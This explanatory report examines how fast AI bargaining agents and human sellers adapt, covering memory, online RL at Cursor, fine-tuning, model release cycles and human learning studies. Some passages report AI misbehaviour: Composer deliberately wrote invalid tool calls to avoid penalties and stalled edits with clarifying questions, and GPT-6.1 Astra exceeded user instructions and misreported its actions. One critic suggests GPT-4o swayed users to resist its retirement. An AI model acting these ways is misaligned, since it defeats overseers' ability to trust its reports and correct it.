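The *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) is a larger test with newer models. It gives agents 120 sequences of five work assignments, and they must pass each assignment to reach the next. The weights stay fixed, but agents can keep notes throughout. The best of 17 combinations of model and agent software, Claude Code with Opus 5, completed 47.67% of assignments, even with feedback and a second try after each failure. A more skilled agent would also complete more assignments, so this score does not measure learning. As the experimenters point out, isolating the effect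 of what agents retained would require repeating the test with the agents' knowledge reset before each sequence.

In the test, six models completed 28.17% of assignments on average with one program and 16.75% with another. Two agents with identical weights can therefore perform very differently over a long series of tasks, depending on the software around them. The programs differ in more than their memory, so the test doesn't show how much of the gap comes from learning.

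### Why a longer record can slow an agent down

In the 4–6 game, the agent does best to demand 4 once more than a third of sellers demand 6. Suppose its notes cover only deals in which sellers demanded 4, and then every seller starts demanding 6. If the agent gives all its notes equal weight, it will switch to demanding 4 once the new deals make up more than a third of the total, or once there are more than half as many new deals as old ones. It needs 6 new deals if its notes hold 10 old ones, and 501 if they hold 1,000. If it kept only the last 10 deals, 4 new deals would be enough.

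More memory can therefore make an agent slower to adapt. The company may still benefit, since in Young's model the side that consults more past deals does better in the long run.

Sharing notes between sessions doesn't solve the problem. If 300 sellers have each made 10 deals, a shared record contains 3,000, and the agent needs 1,501 new ones before it changes course. It reaches that number in the sixth round of orders, the same round in which an agent with a separate record for each seller would change. An agent with a shared record learns much faster at the beginning, because a single round provides 300 observations instead of one, but it responds much more slowly when only one seller changes, because that seller accounts for one deal in 300.

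Real agents don't give every note equal weight, and some rely too much on old ones. Asawa and colleagues often saw agents stick to mistaken early beliefs despite feedback that their answers were wrong. They also divided each system's gain into stability (how well it reuses old knowledge when conditions change) and plasticity (how well it learns under the new conditions). Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad was the most stable system but adapted less well to new information. Systems that kept the full history adapted faster but tended to rely too heavily on recent problems.

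The difference may come from what a note leaves out. A summary such as "this seller accepts 4" omits the fact that the evidence is a year old, while a full history includes the last three refusals in order. Deleting or updating old notes can help. Anthropic advises customers to remove stale ones, and OpenAI's background process revises memories over time. Two agents with equally long records may therefore adapt at different speeds if they maintain them differently.

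### A new version every five hours

Online learning changes the weights themselves. The best-documented example comes from Cursor, a company that makes software for writing code. Its model Composer edits code at a programmer's request. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described how Cursor trains it on live use. RL stands for reinforcement learning, a kind of training that makes a model more likely to repeat actions that earned a high reward. Each cycle has five steps:

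1. Cursor collects billions of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes, from people's interactions with the current version.
2. Software converts users' reactions into rewards.
3. The training program calculates how to adjust all the weights in light of those rewards, and applies the changes.
4. Cursor runs the new version through a set of tests to check that it hasn't become significantly worse at anything.
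5. If the results are good, the new version replaces the old one.

The whole cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions in a day. Cursor measured the effect on Composer 1.5 by giving different versions to different users. Composer's edits remained in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and response times fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues don't report how many cycles these improvements took.

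Cursor had already used the method on Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept with the Tab key or ignore. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, reports that releasing a version and collecting data for the next step takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

In their simplified example of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the programmer accepts, a suggestion earns 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) on average, which simplifies to p − 0.25. The model therefore does best to make a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%.

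The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, programmers accepted about as many suggestions per request as before. The main change was that Tab made fewer suggestions that they rejected. With a different reward, training on the same reactions could have made Tab suggest more often.

Both models need frequent releases because the training method works best on data from the version being trained, and people's reactions to last week's version reflect how that version behaved.

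### Many users, one set of weights

Individual reactions are unreliable evidence of an edit's quality. A programmer may delete a good edit because the project has changed direction, or keep a bad one without reading it. Jackson and colleagues describe the training signal as noisy and say that progress requires large batches.

Suppose programmers used to keep 80% of Composer's edits. A 2.28% increase would bring this to about 82%. But two batches of 1,000 edits from one unchanged model would differ by at least that much about 30% of the time by chance. With a million edits in each batch, this would almost never happen.

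Cursor pools reactions from many users, so one person has almost no effect on the next version. If a developer trained a buying agent this way on deals with 300 sellers, a single stubborn seller would supply one three-hundredth of the evidence. That seller might persuade the agent to demand less during a conversation, or get a note into its memory, but refusing wouldn't change the weights much. If a hundred more sellers began to refuse, the next versions might well demand less from everyone.

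Pooled training is thus closer than personal memory to the bargaining models, in which one population responds to another. But in the model by Veller and colleagues, individuals change one at a time, while a new version can replace every copy of an AI system at once. A seller who has never refused anything could suddenly get a better offer because of what other sellers did.

Jackson and colleagues are also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations or types of work. Each group would have more influence over its own version, but each version would have less data to average out the noise.

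### Short cycles and small steps

In Veller and colleagues' terms, a five-hour cycle is a short generation time. Selection strength corresponds roughly to how much each update changes the model's behaviour for a given difference in reward. The developer controls this through the reward and the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move in each update. Pooling acts like a large population because it makes the model's behaviour track the rewards more reliably.

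A model that is updated often can still adapt slowly if each update changes it only a little. Suppose a buying agent demands 4 in only 10% of negotiations, and sellers' reactions now favour demanding 4. If each update raises the odds of demanding 4 by 1%, the agent needs about 440 updates to reach 90%, which takes about three months at one update every five hours. If each update raises the odds by 10%, it takes about ten days. A sales manager who changes course after three orders could be faster or slower than this agent, depending on how often orders arrive.

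The pace of business also limits how often a system can be updated. Composer currently gets most of its feedback within an hour, and Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become less frequent as it takes on longer tasks. Packaging orders produce feedback even more slowly. If 300 sellers each receive one order a month, only about two deals close in every five-hour period, far too few to learn from. The company would have to wait for more deals before each update, or a software provider would have to combine data from many companies.

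### Learning the recorded reward

In the bargaining models, each side responds to what it earns. An AI model in training responds to the reward that the developer's software records, and in two cases at Cursor that reward did not match what users wanted.

Composer reads files and runs commands by writing instructions called tool calls. Cursor at first excluded examples with invalid tool calls from Composer's training data. Composer learned to write invalid tool calls on purpose on tasks where it was likely to fail, because it would then never be penalized for failing. Cursor fixed this by treating those examples as failures.

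In the other case, Composer's reward depended partly on the edits it made, and code it didn't write could not earn a penalty. It learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Such questions are sensible when a request is unclear, but the reward didn't limit them, and Composer began to make far fewer edits. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with in live use than in simulated training, because real users notice when their work isn't getting done. That is plausible, but users' annoyance can discourage a trick only if it affects the reward. In both cases, people at Cursor had to find the problem and correct it.

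A buying agent could go wrong in the same ways. If its developer discarded negotiations that ended without an answer, the agent might learn to let difficult ones end that way. If the developer gave a reward of 1 for every deal and 0 for every failure, demanding 4 would always earn the full reward. Training would push the agent towards 4 even in a market where only 5% of sellers demand 6 and the company would earn an average of 5.7 by demanding 6. The agent would adapt quickly but to the wrong payoffs, and the sellers' larger share would have little to do with how fast either side adapts.

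### How common training on live use is

Cursor's approach is unusual. In their account of Tab, Jackson and colleagues say most other providers train on fixed datasets or use paid labellers, and give users a new model only every few months. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) also describes the standard practice as deploying a trained model as a "static artifact" that gains nothing from its interactions. It proposes a loop in which a model extracts lessons from written feedback, training builds them into the weights, and the improved model goes back into use to collect more feedback.

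One obstacle is that most conversations lack a clear reward like the press of a Tab key. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) notes that there are still no effective ways to learn directly from such conversations, and proposes using the person's next message. Its method compares the model's original response with the one it would have given had it already seen that message. Applying this method to real conversations improved how well models followed instructions. In a negotiation, though, the next message may be a seller's complaint that the offer is too low. A model trained this way might learn to treat the complaint as a correction and offer more.

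Some other developers update their models often, but frequent updates aren't necessarily online learning. Huanqiu, a Chinese news site, reported in June 2026 that ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-Evolving would get two to four updates a month, a schedule that ordinary training on prepared data could also support. Doolpa's *xAI Launches Grok 4.20* (2026) says that Grok 4.20 updates its capabilities weekly based on real-world use, but this second-hand product report is weaker evidence than Cursor's account of its own training.

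OpenAI may use chats from personal ChatGPT accounts to improve its models if the user leaves the relevant setting on. Collecting chats for later training is different from updating a deployed model every few hours. By default, OpenAI doesn't train on content from business accounts, so if the packaging company negotiated through one, the sellers' refusals would not change the model's weights. The agent could retain what it learned from them only in its context and notes.

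## Frozen models, fine-tuning and new releases

Most deployed models don't learn from use, so the packaging company's agent will probably run on a frozen model until someone fine-tunes or replaces it. That may happen after two months or after more than a year. The agent's behaviour can still change in the meantime, because the people who run it control much of what goes into its context.

### What can vary while the weights stay the same

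A developer can change a service without changing the model. OpenAI's *Changelog* notes that GPT-5.2 became about 40% faster in February 2026 with the same weights. That change affected only speed, but others can affect answers. In September, OpenAI fixed a bug in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna encode images, and advised customers who use images to retest their systems.

Customers control more, since they write the agent's instructions, choose its tools and can often set how much it reasons before answering. Since October 2026, customers of OpenAI's agent service have been able to replace an agent's tools in the middle of a session. According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, Google opened a preview in December that lets customers send new standing instructions partway through a conversation. A purchasing manager could use this to raise the agent's price limit while it was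 talking to a seller. If the manager did so because too many deals were failing, the AI side would be adapting to payoffs even though its weights were frozen.

A correction typed into the conversation is less durable. *Interview with Minji Park* (Smith, 2026) describes how Park, a doctoral student, spent months telling a language model to write more simply. Each time, it apologised but went back to complicated sentences a few turns later. Park and two co-authors then tested 44 conversations in which a user gives a fact and later replaces it. At first, deleting the old line from the prompt worked as well as retracting it from the stored record that the model reads. On the next turn, the deleted line was back in 31 of the 44 cases and the retracted line in none. A seller who tells the agent that 94 is no longer acceptable has the same problem unless a program updates the record.

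A model's weights can change while its name stays the same. A company that requests a dated version, such as the GPT-5 of 7 August 2025, gets the same weights every time. OpenAI also offers the name "chat-latest" for whatever model ChatGPT currently uses, and it moved that name to newer models in June, August and October 2026. Whether the sellers face a frozen model can therefore depend on which name the company's software requests.

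### Fine-tuning

A company that wants different weights can start from an existing model. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. The company collects examples. For a buying agent, these could be past negotiations, each ending with the reply the company would have liked.
2. It uploads them to a developer's service and chooses a base model.
3. A training program runs the model on each example and adjusts the weights to make the desired reply more likely, often going through the whole set several times.
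4. The program saves the weights at intervals, as checkpoints. The company tests these on examples it held back, because a model that has trained too long on a small set may do worse on anything new.
5. The company connects its agent to the best version, which then stays frozen until the next round.

The training run may take only hours for a few thousand examples. Collecting good examples and testing the result usually takes much longer.

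This procedure, supervised fine-tuning, teaches a model to imitate. In 2025, OpenAI added two other methods for some of its models. Direct preference optimisation uses pairs of replies in which one is better, and reinforcement fine-tuning scores the model's own attempts. Any of the three methods can change an agent's demands, but the change counts towards adaptation speed only if it depends on what the agent has been earning from those demands. Training an agent on a star negotiator's transcripts from five years ago would not count, because the agent would be copying demands that suited other sellers.

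Choosing the most profitable recent deals as training examples would take payoffs into account, but it could still teach the agent to make the wrong demand. Suppose 60% of sellers now demand 6. The agent earns 4 by demanding 4 and only 2.4 on average by demanding 6. But its most profitable deals are all ones in which it demanded 6 and the seller happened to demand 4. An agent trained on those deals would demand 6 more often and earn less. To prevent this, the company would also have to include failed negotiations in the training data.

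OpenAI is also closing self-service fine-tuning in stages. Organisations that had never used it lost access in May 2026, and existing customers won't be able to start new training after 6 January 2027. Customers also lose a tuned model when OpenAI shuts down its base model. GPT-4.1, which customers could tune, shuts down on 14 January 2027, so companies will lose their tuned versions of it eight days after they lose the ability to train new ones.

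Google is moving the other way. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* announced general access to supervised fine-tuning for Gemini 3.8 Flash on 20 November 2026. Customers can also continue tuning an already tuned model with new examples, which would suit a company that wanted to update its agent every month. But when fine-tuning became generally available, Gemini 3.8 Flash had been out for 79 days, and Google had released a successor, Gemini 4 Hydrogen, the week before.

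### How often new versions arrive

The table shows recent releases in one product line from each of three developers.

| Product line | Versions and release dates | Days between releases |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's main GPT models | GPT-5 (7 Aug 2025), 5.1 (13 Nov), 5.2 (11 Dec), 5.4 (5 Mar 2026), 5.5 (24 Apr), 5.6 (9 Jul), 6 Astra (3 Sep), 6.2 Astra (17 Nov) | 98, 28, 84, 50, 76, 56, 75 |
| Google's faster Gemini models | 3.5 Flash (19 May 2026), 3.6 Flash (21 Jul), 3.7 Flash (13 Aug), 3.8 Flash (2 Sep), 4 Hydrogen (12 Nov) | 63, 23, 20, 71 |
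| Anthropic's Claude Opus | 4.6 (5 Feb 2026), 4.7 (16 Apr), 4.8 (28 May), 5 (24 Jul), 5.5 (22 Sep) | 70, 42, 57, 60 |

The date for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from endoflife.date's *OpenAI API models*. The Opus dates are inferred from Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, which gives the earliest date each model might retire. This seems to be a year after the model's release. For Claude Fable 5.2, it is exactly a year after Google Cloud began offering the model.

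On average, a new version arrived every six to ten weeks, but customers don't have to adopt it straight away because old versions stay available for a while.

| Model | Released | Withdrawn | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 14 Apr 2025 | 14 Jan 2027 | 21 months |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17 Jun 2025 | 1 Dec 2026 | 17 months |
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | 11 Dec 2026 | 16 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 Sep 2025 | 30 Nov 2026 | 14 months |
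| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 Aug 2025 | 5 Aug 2026 | 12 months |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 18 Nov 2025 | 9 Mar 2026 | Under 4 months |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 Oct 2026 | 15 Dec 2026 | 2 months |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 13 Aug 2026 | 8 Oct 2026 | 8 weeks |

Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model. OpenAI promises six months for its generally available models, although it gave customers of GPT-4.1 only three. After the retirement date, requests to the old model fail, so the customer has to pick a new one. Google often redirects requests instead. Since 8 October 2026, Google has sent every request for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash, so an agent built on 3.7 Flash would have switched to different weights even if the company using it did nothing.

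These dates apply to the developers' own services. Partner platforms that offer Claude can set different dates, and a company that downloads an open-weight model can keep it indefinitely.

The release cycle therefore sets the fastest pace at which new releases could change the agent's weights, and the retirement date sets the slowest. A seller with one order a month would deal with each version about twice if the packaging company adopted every release, but might deal with the same weights for 12 to 20 orders if the company waited for retirement. The pace at which agents' weights change can differ this much between two companies that buy from the same developer.

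### When one side doesn't move

Between changes, only the sellers adjust. Let y now be the share of orders on which the frozen agent demands High. As in the replicator model, sellers do better with Low when y > 1 − L/H.

That threshold is one third when the demands are 4 and 6, and three quarters when they are 2 and 8. If the agent demands High half the time, the sellers therefore settle on Low in the first game and on High in the second. The sellers' opening demands don't matter, because nothing they do affects y.

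If every value of y is equally likely, the sellers settle on Low in two thirds of cases when the demands are 4 and 6, but in only one quarter when they are 2 and 8. These figures match the limits that the replicator equations approach as one side becomes extremely fast relative to the other, with the frozen agent as the slow side.

The agent's earnings depend both on which demand the sellers choose and on whether the agent's behaviour is mixed, because an agent with mixed behaviour wastes some of its orders. The table shows the averages for demands of 4 and 6.

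| Agent demands 6 | Sellers settle on | Agent earns | Sellers earn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 6 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| 20% of the time | 6 | 3.2 | 4.8 |
| 30% of the time | 6 | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| 40% of the time | 4 | 4.8 | 4.0 |
| Always | 4 | 6.0 | 4.0 |

An agent that demands 6 on 30% of orders does worse than one that never demands 6. The sellers still do best by demanding 6 themselves, so the agent loses a deal each time it does the same. At 40%, the sellers lower their demands and the agent gets its 6. Averaged over all values of y, the agent earns 4.67 and the sellers 4.33. With demands of 2 and 8, the agent averages 2.75 and the sellers 4.25.

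Being frozen therefore helps an agent only if it already demands enough. O'Connor explains the Red King effect with an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver can win by visibly throwing the steering wheel out of the window, which forces the other driver to swerve, but this works only if the car is heading straight. A frozen agent that demands Low is like a driver who throws away the wheel after starting to turn, and the sellers learn to demand High from it.

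In practice, y isn't random, because the company can tell the agent to demand 6 every time. If the agent obeys, the sellers will learn to accept 4. They can learn this from what their own demands earn, without knowing that the weights are frozen. The demand that counts is the one the agent finally sticks to. An agent that always gives in after three refusals has a y of zero against any seller patient enough to wait.

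### A new version as a generation

The six to ten weeks between versions are not necessarily the AI side's generation time. In Veller and colleagues' model, members change one by one and tend to copy higher earners, but a release need not work that way.

A new release can change behaviour in a single jump. Suppose the old version demanded 6 on 90% of orders and the new one does so on 20%. With demands of 4 and 6, the sellers' best response switches from Low to High as soon as the new version is released. A population under the replicator equations would have to pass through every value in between, and payoffs would push it back long before it reached 20%. The very long waits before an established convention collapses by accident therefore do not protect it from a release.

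Published comparisons don't show how much successive versions differ in bargaining, but even a change in default settings could matter. OpenAI set the default reasoning level to medium for GPT-5, none for GPT-5.1, and medium again for GPT-5.5. In Zeng and colleagues' basket game, pairs of GPT-5.2 copies did much better in the few games where reasoning was on. A company that adopts a new version and keeps the same instructions could therefore find that its agent bargains differently just because the default changed. But if the instructions firmly require a demand of 6 and both versions obey, the convention can survive the switch, and the sellers may notice nothing.

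The developer may also change its models for reasons unrelated to what they earn in negotiations. For example, OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October 2026, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (CNA, 2026), a Reuters story. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) adds that people expected the model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. But in tests it could go beyond a user's instructions and then describe its actions inaccurately, according to *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (IANS, 2026). On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it wouldn't release the model, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

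Suppose the packaging company's agent ran on GPT-6 Astra and demanded 6, and GPT-6.1 Astra would have demanded 4. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra would then have preserved the company's larger share until at least 17 November, when GPT-6.2 Astra came out. Nobody would have intended this, and the sellers' refusals would have played no part. If GPT-6 Astra had demanded 4 and GPT-6.1 Astra would have demanded 6, the same decision would have benefited the sellers.

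Safety training could change how a model bargains as a side effect. For example, a model that has learned to respect limits and report honestly might be less inclined to bluff about its budget. Even frequent changes of this kind wouldn't add to the agent's adaptation speed, because they wouldn't be responses to payoffs.

Payoffs can still shape an agent's behaviour when customers choose between versions. Evolution can work with rare useful mutations, as long as selection favours them when they occur. If the packaging company tried each new model on a sample of orders and kept whichever earned more, its agent would adapt to the sellers even if the developer had never thought about bargaining. OpenAI advises customers to run typical requests on both models before switching, and to compare outputs, response times and cost. A buyer could also compare the prices each model obtained. This selection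 is slow, though, because it can act only when a new version comes out. Customers also can't keep an old version once it is retired.

### A million copies as one learner

In the model by Veller and colleagues, a larger population responds more reliably to payoffs. The copies of a frozen model aren't a population in the relevant sense, so an AI system doesn't gain this advantage by running as a million copies.

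Suppose half the human buyers in a market always demand 6 and the other half always demand 4. If demanding 6 earns more, some of the buyers who demand 4 can imitate those who demand 6, and the share demanding 6 grows. If the buyers are instead copies of a model that demands 6 half the time and 4 otherwise, the sellers see the same mixture. But a copy that has just earned 6 is no more likely to demand it the next day, and the other copies can't imitate it. The share of demands for 6 stays at one half for as long as the model's weights, instructions and notes stay the same.

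In Veller and colleagues' model, a bad demand is also very unlikely to spread through a large population by chance. But a release can give every copy the same bad demand on the first day, so a million copies are as exposed to this kind of mistake as a single buyer.

Using one model also makes the outcome less predictable. Suppose 300 human buyers each have a fixed habit, with every value of y equally likely, and the sellers can't tell them apart. The buyers' average will be very close to one half, so the sellers will almost certainly settle on Low when the demands are 4 and 6, and on High when they are 2 and 8. If all 300 buyers use the same model and instructions, they share a single value of y, which determines the outcome for the whole market. The sellers then have a one in three chance of settling on High in the first game and a one in four chance of settling on Low in the second.

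It is more useful to count the parts of the AI side that can change separately. A hundred companies that run the same model with their own instructions and notes can behave like a hundred learners with similar tendencies. A company that also has its own tuned weights is a more independent learner. When Google redirects requests from one model to the next, all the companies using the old model change at the same time, though their instructions and notes may still lead them to change in different ways.

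The copies gather evidence as a large population would. After one round of 300 orders, a purchasing manager can estimate to within about five percentage points the share of sellers who demand 6, but the copies won't act on that estimate by themselves.

### Feedback from one version to the next

Successive releases could still respond to payoffs, though slowly. Developers hear from users of one version before they finish the next, and new training data can include text that people wrote about earlier models. If agents built on one version kept losing money, customers would complain or leave, giving the developer a reason to train the next version differently.

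There is good evidence that complaints can have this effect on some kinds of behaviour. When Google released Gemini 3.6 Flash in July 2026, it said that the new model addressed developers' feedback about wordy answers and used fewer tokens than 3.5 Flash. Wordy answers had cost customers money, because they pay for each token, and the response took 63 days.

A similar correction seems harder for bargaining. A customer can see at once that an answer is too long, but a company that pays 96 can't see whether the seller would have accepted 94. Developers also sell the same models to buyers and sellers, whose complaints would call for opposite changes. And since OpenAI doesn't train on business customers' content by default, the negotiations may never reach the people or programs that shape the next version.

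Users can also become attached to a model for reasons unrelated to how well it serves them. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* describes a campaign to keep GPT-4o. One critic took this as a sign that the model had become so good at catering to people's preferences that it influenced them to resist its retirement. If that is right, user feedback partly reflects preferences shaped by an earlier model. Users could then keep a pleasant AI negotiator in service even if it usually paid too much.

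Training on text may not correct a losing habit either, because it rewards a model for predicting what people write, whether or not the behaviour they describe works. Barrie and Törnberg argued that models can reproduce what they have read about the games they play. Suppose sellers write online that AI buyers always give in after three refusals. A later model trained on those posts could learn to hold out longer, but it could equally learn that this is how AI buyers behave.

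Even if every release moved the agent's demands in the right direction, ten steps would take about 20 months at one release every 60 days. A system like Cursor's, which can update every five hours, could take ten steps in about two days. A company that skips versions would wait longer than 20 months.

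## How fast people learn, and the test of the speed effect on human groups

A frozen agent doesn't change until its next version, while the sales managers can learn from every order, so people would be the faster side. But people also learn at more than one speed. A manager may work out within a few orders how one company's agent behaves, and still take years to change their mind about AI buyers in general.

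### One partner and the whole community

Hawkins, Franke and colleagues (2021), in *From partners to populations*, explain both speeds with a single model of how people learn what words mean to others. Each person has expectations about a particular partner and about that partner's community. With a stranger, people start from what they expect of the community. The stranger's behaviour then changes their view of the stranger a lot and their view of the community a little.

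The model uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence:

P(φ, Θ | D) ∝ P(D | φ) · P(φ | Θ) · P(Θ)

Here D is what the partner has done so far, φ is how this partner uses words, and Θ is how the community uses them. The formula weights each combination of φ and Θ by how plausible that Θ was before the interaction, how common that φ would be in such a community, and how likely a partner with that φ was to produce D.

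The same calculation works for demands. Suppose a manager thinks that firm buying agents demand 6 on 90% of orders and soft ones demand 6 on 10%. The manager considers it equally likely that 80% or 20% of the agents in the market are firm.

| What the manager has seen | Chance that this agent is firm | Chance that the next new agent is firm |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 50% |
| One demand for 6 | 90% | 64% |
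| Three demands for 6 from one agent | 99.9% | 68% |
| Three demands for 6 from each of three agents | Over 99.9% | 79% |

After three orders, the manager is almost certain about this agent. The figure for the next agent can't rise above 68% however often the first one demands 6, because those orders are evidence about a single agent. Only experience with other agents can raise it further. A manager who regarded all AI buyers as one machine would learn about all of them at the faster rate, which would be sensible only if they shared a model and instructions.

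Older evidence also counts for less in the simulations by Hawkins and colleagues. Each past round has 80% of the weight of the one after it, so a round ten steps back has about a tenth of the weight of the latest. They chose that figure rather than measuring it in people, though other values gave similar results.

The main evidence comes from picture-naming games. A pair can shorten "the upside-down martini glass in a wire stand" to "martini" after three to six repetitions. In a 1992 experiment by Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark, a new listener replaced the first after six rounds. Speakers went back to long descriptions and then shortened them again. If they had held a single set of expectations for every listener, they would have kept using the short names.

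A 2010 experiment by Fay and colleagues shows the slower kind of learning. Groups of eight played a drawing game in which each person worked with the other seven in turn. People started almost from scratch with each of their first few partners, but with later partners their opening drawings looked more and more like those they had settled on before. Only four groups took part, so the experiment gives a rough idea of the pace.

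Speakers in these games also respond to success, keeping their descriptions long if the listener keeps making mistakes. This response counts towards their adaptation speed. Hawkins and colleagues leave open what happens when one party has more power or status and the other has to do more of the adapting.

### Months of use, few new habits

People who use AI systems for months change less than these experiments might suggest. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, studied chatbot logs from 7,955 people, recorded between April 2023 and May 2024, and separated what people asked for from how they phrased it. The 2,032 most regular users kept making new kinds of request at a steady rate, about two every three sessions, but mostly stopped trying new phrasings after about five sessions. By the twentieth session, a typical user on the fitted curves has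 made about 14 kinds of request and used only three or four kinds of phrasing.

People's first few sessions predict a lot about how they write later. Those who wrote "please" in their first five sessions used it in 29% of later ones, compared with 2.5% for everyone else. Zhu and colleagues attribute this largely to early habit. Their analysis allows for differences between users, but each user has only one set of first sessions, so it can't easily separate a habit that began by chance from politeness the person already had. The study also covers only the first message of each session, so it can't establish whether people pick up the AI's vocabulary.

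A new model can loosen these habits. When 246 people moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, their first phrasings with the new model differed from their last ones with the old model about as much as a beginner's phrasings differ from one another. These people had chosen to switch, so they may already have been inclined to experiment. If the pattern is general, a release could make people start learning again, at least if they know that the model has changed.

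Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, found similarly stable habits among 11,905 people who used Microsoft's Bing Copilot between April and September 2024. Between the first and last quarters of each person's active days, messages became 6–10% more complex, judged by sentence length, and the share of completed tasks rose by 0–2%. The changes across all users were about three times as large, because people who joined later behaved differently from earlier users.

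A population can therefore change faster than its members do. If packaging firms hired new sales managers who were used to dealing with AI, the sellers' average demand could shift without anyone changing their mind. In the bargaining models, this would count as adaptation only if managers who earned less were more likely to be replaced.

More recent data could reflect faster learning, but they could also reflect differences between users. Anthropic (2026), in *Anthropic Economic Index report*, compared people using Claude in February 2026. Those who had signed up at least six months earlier had a success rate about 5 percentage points higher, or 4 points after accounting for differences in task, model, country and type of use. But Claude itself judged which conversations had succeeded. The report also compared different people at one time, so early adopters may have been more skilled from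 the start, and people who got poor results may have left. Hicke and Tomlinson found small gains within individuals, which suggests that much of this gap may not come from learning, though they studied an older product.

People do seem to concede more to AI over time, in the form of control and privacy:

- New users of Anthropic's coding agent let it run without approving its actions in about 20% of sessions, and more experienced users do so more often, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.
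- *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) analysed the chat histories of 300 people. By mid-2025, most had revealed personal data, and the kinds of data had become more varied over time.
- In *Tailored to you* (2026), people felt closer to a chatbot over repeated sessions and volunteered more information about themselves. The study couldn't establish whether one caused the other.

Such trends are easy to overinterpret. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) followed people who used a flattering, balanced or challenging AI for three weeks. In separate tests of each version, people consulted the flattering one on subjective personal questions significantly more often as the weeks passed (p = 0.03), while the rise for the balanced one was not significant (p = 0.19). But a direct comparison found no significant difference between the three trends (p = 0.99), so people may simply have been getting used to having an AI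 to ask.

Chatbots also give people little reason to change how they write because, as Zhu and colleagues point out, a clumsy request usually still gets an acceptable answer. Under the replicator dynamics, a small difference in payoff produces slow change. A packaging firm loses the whole order if its price is refused, so its manager has a stronger reason to learn. These studies therefore probably understate how fast people adapt when they bargain.

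### Six people against two

Mohseni, O'Connor and Rubin (2019), in *On the emergence of minority disadvantage*, tested the Red King effect on people bargaining for money. They ran 14 sessions of eight people each, for a total of 112 people. In every session, a program permanently assigned six people to a majority and two to a minority. Each session lasted 100 rounds, and people played only against members of the other group.

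Participants played the packaging market game, with demands of 4 and 6. Mohseni and colleagues left out the even split because people in experiments are strongly drawn to it. The instructions were to "choose 4" or "choose 6", and didn't call these demands or mention the groups. After each game, both players saw both choices and payoffs. Everyone received $7, plus their average payoff from five randomly chosen rounds.

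The two minority members played in all 100 rounds and each majority member played in about 33, so the minority gained experience three times as fast. In a simulation with the same group sizes, the majority ended up with the larger share 65% of the time.

In the first 20 rounds, the two groups demanded 4 about equally often, differing by only 2 percentage points. In the last 20, the minority did so 69% of the time and the majority 50%. The minority demanded 4 more often in nine of the 14 sessions, by more than 25 points in seven of them. The majority demanded 4 more often by over 25 points in only one session.

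Mohseni and colleagues report that the minority earned less. They give no average earnings, but the difference can be calculated from the demands. When two players choose differently, the one who demands 4 gets 2 less, so with a gap of 19 points, a minority member earns 0.38 less per game than a majority member. If each player's choice was independent of the opponent's, minority members earned about 3.7 per game in the last 20 rounds and majority members about 4.1. That adds up to only 7.8 of the available 10, because most sessions had moved towards a convention but not reached one, and many pairs still both demanded 6 or both demanded 4.

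The statistical evidence is modest. The p-value for the final gap is 0.04, and the chance of detecting an effect of this size with 14 sessions was only 58%. The data are about 3.4 times as likely if the effect exists as if it doesn't. The growth of the gap over the session has slightly stronger support, with a p-value of 0.027. Mohseni and colleagues call the main result suggestive rather than conclusive.

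Their test was also one-sided, meaning it could detect a gap only in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would give a borderline result, with a p-value of about 0.08 from the reported average and variance or about 0.05 from the individual session figures, which average to a slightly larger gap of 21 points.

Another difficulty is that Mohseni and colleagues varied group size instead of varying speed directly, and group size also changes how many different people each player faces. Suppose everyone first chooses at random, then picks the best reply to the other group's choices. Demanding 6 is better only if more than two thirds of the other group demand 4. For a majority member, this requires both minority members to demand 4, which happens 25% of the time. For a minority member, it requires at least five of the six majority members to demand 4, which happens 11% of the time. The minority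 would then lean towards 4 even if its members learned no faster than the majority, much as in the network model by O'Connor and Rubin.

An experiment could separate the two explanations by using groups of equal size and letting one side change its demand only every third round. It could also repeat the game with demands of 2 and 8, where a speed effect should reverse but a general tendency for minorities to do worse should not.

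### Can these models explain real groups?

Feiten (2023), in *The Map/Territory Relationship in Game-Theoretic Modeling of Cultural Evolution*, doubts that these models in their present form can explain sexist and racist discrimination in academic collaborations. Feiten argues that none of the three usual defences gives the models strong support. This objection was also on the programme of the 2022 meeting of the Philosophy of Science Association.

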